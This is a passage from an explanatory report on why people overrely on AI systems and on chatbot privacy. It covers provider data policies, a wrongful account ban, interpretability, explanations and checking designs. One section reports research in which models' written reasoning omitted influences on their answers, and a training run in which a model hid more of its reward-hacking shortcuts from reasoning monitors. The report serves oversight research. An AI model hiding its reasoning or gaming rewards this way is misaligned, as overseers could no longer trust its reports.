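| Approving a military target | Seconds to days | Often poor, because nobody may be able to inspect the site | People near the target, or soldiers if a threat is real |
| Following an evacuation robot | Seconds or minutes | Quick if the route is blocked | The person who follows |

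Lack of time explains less of this overreliance than one might expect. Many Tesla drivers had at least five seconds, the Baltimore County principal had 11 minutes after the cancellation, and the police had eight months after Dillon told them he had never been to the town. Extra time helps only if someone uses it to look for different evidence and can still stop the decision.

People with something to lose do not always check either, since drivers risk their own lives by looking away. Still, who bears the loss probably matters more when a check takes effort. Suppose a detective needs 30 minutes to verify where a candidate was on the day of a crime, one candidate in 20 is a false match, and the check exposes four out of five false matches. By the rule used earlier for doctors, the check is worthwhile if a wrongful arrest does more harm than losing 30 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8) = 750 minutes, or 12.5 hours.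 Reid lost nearly a week, but a detective who considers only the time the police would waste on the wrong man may well skip the check.

The people who could fix a system may also not learn of its failures. Ford's cars did not automatically report airbag deployments to the company, and the NTSB found that Ford learned of the two crashes late. The NTSB also concluded that the federal database of crashes involving partial automation is probably incomplete. There is no national count of false matches from face searches, so a police force buying the software cannot find out how often other forces have arrested the wrong person.

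## How trust in a provider affects privacy

A user's trust in a chatbot provider probably affects how much personal information she gives the company, as well as how closely she watches what it does with that information. If the company keeps her words longer than she expected, or shows them to more people, she may never find out, whereas a man arrested after a false face match at least learns that something went wrong. Companies also use automated systems to make decisions about people from their personal data, often without telling them what data the system used. This is a separate problem, because a person can choose not to ask a chatbot a question but can hardly refuse a scan she does not know about.

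### What happens to one health question

A woman who asks a chatbot whether her new HIV medication is safe to take with her antidepressant reveals two diagnoses. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, limits what her doctor can do with that information, but it does not cover consumer health apps, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). Her privacy therefore depends mostly on the company's own policies. OpenAI's and Google's policies affect the most people, since ChatGPT is the main assistant for 58% of US users and Google's Gemini for 25%, according to Jennifer Zou's *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*.

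The provider first stores the user's question. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), a ChatGPT conversation stays in the user's account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then removes it from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions that include conversations kept for legal or security reasons and text already separated from the account to improve its models. Google's Gemini also saves conversations by default. If the user turns this off, Google still keeps them for 72 hours, according to an automated summary of its terms by Terms.Law (2026).

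A person may then read the question. OpenAI lets some staff and contractors see chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, to help users or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. Google (2026) tells users that human reviewers see some of their data, and asks them not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. A user who followed that advice literally would find it hard to ask about HIV medication. In an earlier notice, Google (2025) said it disconnects chats from the user's account before reviewers see them, but this protects her less if she has typed her name or her employer's. It also said it keeps reviewed chats separately, so she cannot remove them by deleting her history. According to Terms.Law, Google keeps these chats for up to three years.

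Both companies also train their models on conversations unless the user opts out, as OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) explains for ChatGPT. Training does not store her sentence as a record, so a model is unlikely to repeat it word for word. There is still some risk, since Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted names and phone numbers from an older language model in 2021. OpenAI says it trains its models not to retain personal information from chats.

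OpenAI passes data to the companies that host its servers and provide other services. On the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, it also uses personal data to choose advertisements, depending on the user's settings. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI stated explicitly for the first time that it receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with marketing partners. OpenAI calls this shared data "limited information". Google does not currently use Gemini chats to show advertisements, according to Terms.Law.

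Finally, the police or a court may demand the question. OpenAI (2026) says it gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process, or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. A lawsuit between other parties can also affect her. In 2025, the court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that the order covered temporary chats, that only a few legal and security staff could see the saved chats, and that OpenAI would not automatically share them with the newspaper. OpenAI's *Response to NYT data demands* shows that the company's promise to delete chats within 30 days had an exception for legal duties, but few users could have foreseen that a copyright case would trigger it. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,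 responded by proposing that conversations with AI be confidential, like those with a doctor or lawyer.

### A promise that changed within a year

Even people who read these policies carefully can have outdated information within months. In January 2026, OpenAI launched a separate health space inside ChatGPT where users could connect their medical records. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI promised not to train its main models on conversations there. But it later found that people with access had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT, where this protection did not apply.

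In July, OpenAI let users draw on their health records in any ChatGPT conversation. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) said that conversations using these records would not be used for training, regardless of the user's settings. By then, more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health. Most of them had presumably not connected any records, so whether their questions could be used for training depended on their settings.

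OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (19 November 2026) excludes the records from training but allows OpenAI to improve its models with conversations that refer to them, if the user's settings allow it. OpenAI says this will make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant. A user who read the July promise had no reason to change her settings to protect these conversations. If she left the setting on and missed the new notice, OpenAI may now use a chat about her test results to improve its models.

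### What use teaches about a provider

Most people will never read these documents, so their trust in the provider must come from elsewhere. Zou asked about this in a June 2026 survey of 1,999 US adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. She recruited them through an online panel and weighted the answers to match the age and education of American AI users, so the results don't describe people who avoid AI. Zou works for Profound, which helps companies track how AI assistants present their brands, so it has an interest in the subject but not in which assistant people prefer.

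Zou writes in her abstract that "trust is earned through use rather than reputation". The figures for ChatGPT and Gemini do not support this, since 54% of non-users ranked ChatGPT in their top three for trust and 60% ranked Gemini there. ChatGPT's share among its users was 78%, so the non-users' share was more than two-thirds of the users'. Anthropic's Claude fits her claim best, with 41% of non-users and 76% of users putting it in their top three, but even there the non-users' share is more than half the users'.

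Respondents knew of about six assistants on average, so if they had chosen three at random, each assistant they knew would have made their top three about half the time. The non-users' figures are therefore weaker evidence of trust than they seem, although most people probably chose at least one assistant they did use, which left fewer places for the others. As in NORC's poll, people may also have started using the assistants they already trusted. Zou accepts that her survey cannot rule this out, and in her conclusion, though not in her abstract, she describes trust as coming from both use and reputation.

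Zou also compared assistants in pairs. Of the people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher, as did 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini. Respondents didn't need to have used both assistants to be counted, though Zou treats them as if they had. Only 1,081 people ranked both ChatGPT and Gemini, although nearly everyone had heard of them, so respondents seem to have ranked only their favourites. If so, a less popular assistant would appear mainly in the rankings of people who like it.

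Trust that comes from using a service is poor evidence about its privacy. A woman who asks ChatGPT something every day learns how useful its answers are, which is what Mayer and colleagues called ability, but she doesn't learn who reads her questions. That depends on the company's integrity, which she can't judge from the answers.

### Telling a machine instead of a person

*Sharing information with AI (versus a human) impairs brand trust* (Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli, 2024) found that people trust a brand less when they disclose information to an AI rather than a human. The research comprised two pilot studies and nine experiments, with 2,887 participants in total. In a typical experiment, people imagined phoning their bank and telling either an AI or a human representative about their savings. They then rated their trust in the bank, which averaged 5.07 with the AI and 5.60 with the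 human.

The researchers also asked how many people would receive the information and whether the representative would exploit it. Participants expected an AI to share it more widely than a human would. Those who expected a larger audience felt more exploited, and those who felt exploited trusted the brand less. The loss of trust was greater among people who worried more about privacy. When participants read that the call was encrypted and that the company would not share the details with third parties, the gap in trust between the AI and the human fell from 0.89 to 0.43 points.

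Most of these participants only imagined disclosing anything, but in one experiment they actually answered questions about themselves for a music app. Trust was somewhat lower with an algorithm than with human experts when the questions were about music (3.99 against 4.28), but did not differ when the questions were irrelevant, such as whether the person had life insurance. Participants liked the recommended song equally in both cases. The researchers also ran real advertisements for an invented financial firm. Of the people who saw the version offering human advisers, 1.97% clicked on it, compared with 0.88% for the AI version, or about 23 clicks against eight. Some of those who clicked on the human version may simply have wanted a human to manage their money.

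These results are compatible with people disclosing a lot to chatbots. Lefkeli and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people revealed more to a machine than to a person because they did not expect it to judge them. Someone with an embarrassing symptom may fear both the listener's reaction and what happens to the information later. A chatbot removes the first fear and adds to the second, which is remote and easier to ignore. She may trust the company a little less than she would trust a clinic and still tell it more. People who strongly distrust a provider also tend not to use it, so any count of what its users disclose would miss them.

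People may trust a provider more for reasons unrelated to how it treats their data. In an experiment about a dating app, trust averaged 3.27 for a plain algorithm, 4.39 for a human expert and 4.48 for an algorithm with a humanlike picture, even though the picture didn't change what the app would do with people's answers.

### Concern without action

More than 80% of the people in Zou's survey said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations. Yet about 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on those conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Company records also suggest that few people act on such concerns. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024. OpenAI had about 300 million weekly users at the end of that year, or roughly 400 users for each request, though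 the count probably leaves out people who only deleted a chat.

Zou counted how many of five privacy steps each person had taken: using temporary chats, deleting history, adjusting the assistant's memory, using it while signed out, and paying for privacy. After adjustment for age, education, income and other differences, people who knew their assistant's training policy had taken 0.34 more steps on average than those who did not. Each additional point of concern, on a scale from 1 to 5, was associated with only 0.17 more steps.

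Zou's conclusion that protective behaviour follows knowledge and not concern is too strong. By her own estimates, a person who is two points more concerned takes about as many extra protective steps as one who knows the policy. But four in five people rated their concern at 4 or 5, so differences in concern cannot explain much of why some act and others don't. Knowledge may also result from action, because people who open the privacy settings are likely to learn there that the company trains on chats. A better test would be to tell a random half of users about the policy and then watch their settings.

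Zou also estimated what privacy is worth to users. Each person made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied at random in their monthly price and in whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company trained on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou modelled the appeal of each plan as

appeal = r × review + t × training + s × sponsorship + m × price + chance,

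where review, training and sponsorship are each 1 if the plan includes them and 0 if it does not. The weights r, t, s and m are the values that best fit people's choices. Dividing r by m gives the price cut that would exactly make up for human review. Each extra dollar a month lowered the chance that someone chose a plan by just over one percentage point, and leaving out human review raised it by 11.6 points, so avoiding review was worth about $11.20 a month.

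| What users would pay to avoid, per month | Overall | For non-sensitive tasks | For highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| Sponsored content in answers | $6.46 | About the same | About the same |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

Nobody in the experiment paid anything, and Zou left out the choices in which people rejected both plans. The order of the three values is therefore more believable than the dollar amounts, especially because few people had ever paid for privacy. The order fits the finding by Lefkeli and colleagues that people worry about the humans behind the machine.

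At OpenAI, opting out of training also removes one of the reasons staff may read a user's chats. Many people who would pay to keep humans from reading their chats could get part of that protection for free by opting out, if they knew about this effect.

### The chats that appeared in search results

People can also misjudge a setting they do use. ChatGPT lets users share a conversation by creating a link to it. In 2025, the sharing window included a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with smaller text explaining that the chat could then appear in web searches. That July, *Fast Company* reported that Google was listing nearly 4,500 shared conversations, some of them about mental health, relationships and other private matters. The links did not show users' account names, but some people had typed details that could identify them.

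OpenAI removed the option within about a day. Its head of security, Dane Stuckey, called it a short-lived experiment and said it gave people too many chances to share things by accident. The users had ticked the box themselves, and there was no break-in. Some presumably wanted to publish their chats, so not all 4,500 were mistakes. But someone sending a link to her sister could easily take "discoverable" to mean that her sister could open it. She had little reason to read the smaller text if she assumed that a well-known company would not make it easy to publish her medical history.

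She would also have seen no sign of the error afterwards, because the link worked for her sister as she expected. Removing the option could not fully undo the exposure. The news site 404 Media later reported that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 shared conversations.

### Photographs for the doctor

People have even less control when a company uses their data to make a decision about them. In 2022, Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* reported on a San Francisco father she called Mark. In February 2021, his young son had a painful swelling on his penis. A nurse asked the parents to send photographs before a video consultation, so Mark took some with his phone, which automatically copied them to his Google account. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered.

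Two days after Mark took the photographs, Google told him it had disabled his account because of harmful content that might be illegal. He lost his email, contacts, family photographs and phone number, which he also had through Google. He guessed the reason and explained it in an appeal, but Google refused to restore the account. Google had also reported him, and police had obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and files. He learned about the investigation that December from a police letter. The investigator had concluded that no crime had occurred, but could not reach Mark because his phone number and email no longer worked.

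Companies have long searched for images of child abuse by comparing uploads with a database of known images, but this method cannot flag a new photograph. Google also uses an AI system, introduced in 2018, to recognise uncatalogued abusive images, and human reviewers check what it flags. In Mark's case, Google said that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs, and that they had later found a video in his account of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video, but said it sounded like an innocent family moment.

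A reviewer could not have settled the case from the picture alone, because the evidence that mattered was the nurse's request. Mark's own explanation would not have been enough either, since an abuser could say the same thing. But the medical record and the police finding were independent of both the picture and his word. Mark sent Google the police report, but Google did not restore his account. Hill also found a father in Houston who photographed his son's infection at a doctor's request, lost his Google account and was then cleared by police.

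Scanning for child sexual abuse material does find abused children, and a missed case can be far worse than a lost account. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over such material in 2021. An error rate of one in 1,000 would mean that about 270 of those accounts were wrongly disabled, but outsiders cannot work out the real rate. The usual measures of success may also hide these mistakes. The American clearing house that receives the reports said it had alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims that year, and Hill reported that the sons of both fathers were among them.

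### Why privacy errors are harder to notice

A privacy breach can be harder for a patient to notice than a wrong prescription. A patient who takes the wrong drug may stay ill, which gives her and her doctor a reason to reconsider the treatment. But if someone copies her conversation with a chatbot, she sees no change. The harm may come years later and from someone other than the provider. If a colleague seems to know about her HIV diagnosis, she can't tell whether the information came from the chatbot, a pharmacy or a friend.

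A hospital can look for hidden medical errors by comparing a system's predictions with patients' outcomes, but users have no such record of what happened to their data. The company holds the access logs and decides what to disclose unless a court or regulator steps in. As noted earlier for doctors, a check is worth making only if it has some chance of finding the error. Even a worried user who looks through her chat history has almost no chance of discovering who has read the copy on the company's servers. Her settings show only what the company has promised. A provider that breaks its promises may therefore lose few customers.

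A user may not be able to recognise any single disclosure as a mistake. Questions about folic acid, nausea and maternity leave each reveal little, but together they suggest that she is pregnant.

Mark learned that a system had misjudged him when Google locked his account. If the system had only flagged him in a hidden file, he would have had nothing to appeal.

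## Whether explanations and changes in design restore checking

Developers can show people more of what a system bases its decisions on, either by building a simpler model or by adding explanations to a complex one. They can also leave the model opaque and change how people receive its advice, for example by asking them for their own answer first. Some philosophers doubt that doctors need to understand a system if it has a good enough record.

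### Open models or proven ones

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should use interpretable models, which a person can follow from input to output. One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, and it can draw on more than 130 facts about a person. Rudin pointed to three short rules that were about as accurate. They predict rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check his age and number of offences against these rules, and anyone can see that they are harsher on young men and object to that.

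Interpretable models can also expose dangerous mistakes. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern arose because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care had saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have discharged some of the patients at highest risk. The researchers found the error because the model consisted of readable rules. A neural network trained on the same records could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

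London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, defends black boxes by comparing them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still do not fully understand why lithium steadies people's moods. They use both because they work. Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue similarly that a doctor can be justified in trusting an algorithm she does not understand if there is good evidence that it is reliable, such as tests of the software, its behaviour under changed conditions and its record of successes and failures. They add that a reliable prediction does not settle how to treat the patient.

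Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. A developer could answer her by seriously trying to build an interpretable model and showing that it was less accurate. London wants careful tests of accuracy on the task for which doctors will use the system, and he would not accept a plausible explanation instead. Epic's first sepsis model would not have been justified under either standard, because it spread before outsiders had published a large test of it. The comparison with aspirin is also limited, because aspirin's chemistry is the same in every hospital and every year, whereas a model's accuracy can fall when a hospital has different patients or the developer updates the model.

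London has no reason to prefer a black box to an equally accurate interpretable model, so the two sides disagree only when the black box is more accurate. Critics of interpretability say that choosing the less accurate system could then lead to deaths, and some have called the preference for interpretable models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend that preference in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, partly because a system's benefits depend on what doctors and patients do with its output.

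Interpretability can make up for lower accuracy only if people use it to check the model's outputs. Suppose a black box is wrong in 2% of 10,000 cases and an interpretable model in 3%. Suppose also that doctors who check every output find 30% of the black box's errors and 60% of the interpretable model's, because they can see the basis for each of its outputs. They then miss 140 errors with the black box and 120 with the interpretable model. But if they check only one output in five, they miss 188 with the black box and 264 with the interpretable model.

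Blackman's 2025 review of this debate finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation. That distinction matters less if the clinician supervising the system rarely catches its errors.

Seeing the whole model may not help people catch more of its errors. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Participants who saw how the model weighed each feature were worse at correcting a large mistake it made about an unusual apartment than those who saw only its estimate, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Caruana and colleagues had time to study their model away from any patient, so interpretability may help developers and auditors more than it helps busy nurses.

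### What an explanation reveals

A simple sepsis score called qSOFA gives a patient one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. Two or more points suggest a higher risk of dying. The score needs no separate explanation, because a nurse who knows the three rules can see why her patient scored two. She can also see what the score leaves out, such as leukaemia.

Developers can explain a black box's decision after it is made, which researchers call a post hoc explanation. To explain why an AI judged a hotel review to be fake, for example, a common method called LIME repeatedly deletes random words from the review and records how the AI's answer changes. It then fits a simple formula to those changes and highlights the words with the most weight. The highlighted words describe the formula, which only approximates the AI near that one review. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's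 pros 'not what they appear'* quotes Boris Babic and colleagues, who point out that the opaque function "remains the basis for the AI/ML decisions".

A simple model that approximates a black box to explain it can be less reliable than the black box itself. Suppose that, in 10,000 cases, the simple model gives the same answer as the black box 95% of the time, and the black box is wrong 2% of the time. The two disagree in 500 cases, but the black box makes only 200 errors. A doctor who sees a strange explanation cannot tell whether the diagnosis or the explanation is wrong. Rudin thought this a good reason not to use such explanations in high-stakes decisions. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximation can give users a working understanding of a system, make clinicians more accurate and help them justify their decisions. Experiments can test whether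 clinicians do become more accurate.

Chatbots can explain themselves in ordinary language, and many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text is only partly a record of how they reached the answer, although it looks like one. The same hidden calculations produce both the text and the answer, and nothing guarantees that the text mentions everything that influenced the answer.

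Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. The researchers added a hint about the answer to a question and looked for cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, a person reading the reasoning could not have learned from it that the hint had changed the answer.

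Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what the model did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model failed to mention 11.2% of its shortcuts at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, such words stayed about as common as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

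If those signs track the number of shortcuts, for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from 112 to about 459. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

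A chatbot's explanation can help a doctor even if it leaves out what actually led to the answer. If a chatbot writes that a patient probably has kidney failure because her creatinine is high and she has a dialysis catheter, the doctor can check both facts and judge the argument by them, however the model reached its answer. But the doctor cannot use the explanation to rule out a hidden bias. A model that gives older patients a different diagnosis because of their age may write a sensible medical argument every time and never mention age.

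### When explanations make people check less

An explanation gives people something to check, but it also makes the advice sound more convincing. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested this by having people classify reviews as positive or negative and answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. People did better with its advice than alone, but adding explanations didn't improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

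Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce overreliance under some conditions. In five experiments, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. As an explanation, some participants saw a highlighted path to the exit the AI had picked, which went through a wall if the AI was wrong. In easy mazes, the path made little difference, since people could solve the maze themselves almost as quickly as they could follow it. In hard mazes, following the path was much quicker than solving the maze, and people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers. People also overrelied on the AI less when they could earn more by being right.

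The checking rule can account for both sets of results. With the figures used earlier, a four-minute check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 0.44%, but if a doctor must spend 20 minutes assessing the patient from scratch, the chance must be above 2.2%. At an error rate of 1%, she therefore has reason to check if an explanation includes a test result she can confirm in four minutes, but not if she has no explanation. An explanation that sounds convincing but includes nothing she can confirm may lower her own estimate of the error rate from 3% to 1%. Because checking would still take 20 minutes, she would then skip a check that she would otherwise have made.

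Bansal's participants had to work through most of a law school question to judge an explanation of it, whereas a line through a maze wall is obviously wrong. Most medical explanations fall between these two in how easy they are to check. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, highlighting on X-rays showed which areas had influenced a biased model, but it barely reduced the harm the model did.

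The radiology experiment mentioned earlier, from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, seems more encouraging at first. It tested GPT-4's advice on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw five possible diagnoses with a short justification of each, and a third saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. A fourth group had no AI advice.

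| What the radiologists saw | How often the AI was right | Gain over no AI, in percentage points | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| A list of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges show how the figures differed between cases with correct and incorrect explanations. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, which the paper attributes to their being better at spotting the AI's errors. The last column supports that only when they are compared with radiologists who saw the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. They were more accurate with it mainly because they followed correct advice more often and received more of it, since GPT-4 was right more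 often when it reasoned step by step.

The researchers tried to allow for this by adjusting for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the reasoning still did better than the other formats. But it had no significant advantage in the cases where every format was right or every format was wrong. Each format was wrong about only four to seven of the 20 patients, and not always the same ones, so some of the differences in the last column may come from the patients rather than the formats.

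The list of possible diagnoses did badly, although doctors routinely write such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon. The researchers suggest that a list of five possibilities looks complete, so radiologists stop considering others. Doctors who write their own lists have to think of the possibilities themselves.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Some designs try to make people think without explaining anything. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos called these cognitive forcing functions and tested three of them in 2021, in an experiment with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. One design asked for the person's own answer before showing the AI's, another made people wait for the advice, and the third showed it only on request. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw the advice and an explanation at once.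 However, they liked the most helpful designs least, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. The designs also take extra time, so hospital staff might resent or avoid them.

Later results contradict part of this. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave the wrong prediction for four of the 15 students. About half the participants saw the prediction immediately. The others answered first, then saw it and could change their answer. Answering first raised the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 58%. For example, if people who saw the prediction immediately accepted 50% of the wrong ones, those who answered first would accept about 61%.

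Answering first did not make people more selective either. Overall, they agreed with the AI slightly more often, though this could be due to chance. They took 16.4 minutes on average, compared with 13.8 for the others. Their accuracy rose from 67% before they saw the AI's prediction to 73% afterwards, the same as the AI's accuracy on its own.

The two experiments made different comparisons. Buçinca and colleagues compared answering first with seeing the advice and an explanation together, while Spillner and colleagues gave explanations to half the people in each group. The decisions about students also carried low stakes, since participants received £3 whatever they answered. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into their own answer were more open to the AI's suggestion. These people may also have felt they had done their share of the checking. In an earlier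 experiment, veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, so experts may be less willing than lay people to give up a first opinion.

In one trial, doctors were about as accurate overall whether they saw an AI's analysis before or after giving their own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doctors scored 75% without AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who gave their own first. They averaged 631 seconds per case, compared with 688 for the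 others.

Those results do not show how often either group accepted wrong advice. Among doctors who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. The AI was usually right, so doctors who followed it more readily would tend to score higher in this trial, whether or not they could recognise its errors.

The trial also revealed a flaw in the design. Doctors who answered first typed their answer into the system, and the AI then tended to repeat it. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A doctor who sees the AI agree with her may take this as confirmation, even though the AI is partly repeating her answer. Asking the doctor to answer first produces two separate opinions only if the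 AI does not see her answer.

### Warnings and practice

A disclaimer takes almost no time to read. ChatGPT, for example, displays a warning that it can make mistakes. But because the same warning appears beside every answer, users can't use it to tell which answers to doubt. As seen earlier, the students in Skitka's study and the participants in Chevrier's still relied too much on a system after being warned about its limits.

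Studies of disclaimers mostly measure what people think of a message, not whether they act on it. In 2019, Patric Spence and colleagues found that people who had reason to suspect a robot's accuracy considered its news less credible and were less inclined to act on it. Later research on text from generative AI has not found a consistent effect.

A warning about a particular answer is more useful. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with an AI search engine. Participants who saw answers beginning with words such as "I'm not sure, but" agreed with the AI less and gave more correct answers, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong ones. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Participants could also look things up elsewhere, but Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) note in *The Decision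 to Verify* that people with the AI were still less accurate overall than people without it. Such wording also wouldn't warn people about errors the AI makes confidently.

Another approach is to let people see a system fail before they depend on it. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, gave some of their 234 participants practice at finding faults in an AI that judged whether hotel reviews were fake. This group worked through eight reviews, corrected the words the AI had highlighted as its reasons, and learned each time whether the AI had been right, before judging other reviews with its advice. The practice made people follow the AI less and underestimate its accuracy, but they became no better at choosing when to follow it.

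The practice may have misled them. The researchers had chosen examples in which the AI was right half the time, but in the main task it was right 80% of the time. Consider someone who starts out expecting errors in 20% of cases, as firmly as if she had seen two errors in ten cases. After four errors in eight practice cases, her total is six errors in 18, and her estimate rises to 33%. Her distrust is reasonable given the cases she saw, but those cases were unrepresentative. Since most of the AI's advice in the main task was right, much of the advice that people newly rejected was probably right too. Practice on a realistic mix of cases might work better, especially if the errors show where the system is weak, but people would need many more than eight cases to see many errors from an accurate system.

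### Asking a second AI

Another system might be able to identify wrong advice when people cannot. The second Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this with 72 doctors trained in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could read recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had planted. Half the doctors also saw a nudge, a prompt designed to influence their choice without restricting it. The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light beside each recommendation.

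According to the trial's registration, the light's color was based on confidence ratings for the recommendation from three language models, including ChatGPT-5.1 itself. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it, and the true difference could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

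This is promising, because the light can direct a doctor's attention to particular answers. But the score covers all six cases, so it does not show whether the doctors rejected more planted errors, followed more good advice, or did both. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points in each. Each session lasted about 75 minutes with or without the nudge, so the trial does not show whether the light would slow down a busy doctor.

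A warning light can help even if it is not very accurate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the light turns red for 12 of them and for 98 of the 980 correct ones. A doctor who checks only the 110 red cases and finds 90% of the errors in them will catch about 11. If she checked 110 cases at random, she would catch about two. The remaining danger is that she may trust the eight wrong recommendations without a red light more than she would have if there were no light.

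Planted errors probably make such a light look better than it would be in practice. The researchers altered ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason for ChatGPT to assign high confidence to the altered versions. When a model makes its own mistake, it may well rate that mistake as correct, and models trained on similar text may make the same one. If two systems are each wrong in 2% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in about four cases in 10,000. If the second system is also wrong in half of the cases where the first is wrong, both are wrong in 100 cases in 10,000.

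The same problem affects an experiment in which Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was wrong half the time. Participants could open any other website, and a browser extension recorded where they went. Many still accepted wrong answers. Some never checked, while others checked almost everything, even when the chatbot was right, because they assumed the questions were too hard for it.

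People who consulted another AI were more accurate, but those who used an ordinary web search were not. The second AI had an advantage too, because the researchers had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers, which another AI would seldom repeat. People also chose whether to look things up, and probably did so more often when they were unsure, which would make searching look less useful than it is. Everyone could search, so the experiment shows that overreliance persisted when people had the opportunity to check, but it cannot show how much that opportunity reduced overreliance.

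Half the participants used a chatbot with a warm, friendly style, and they agreed with its wrong answers more often than those who used a neutral one. A company that makes its assistant friendlier to attract users may therefore lead them to check its answers less, even if the facts in those answers stay the same.

### The cost of more doubt

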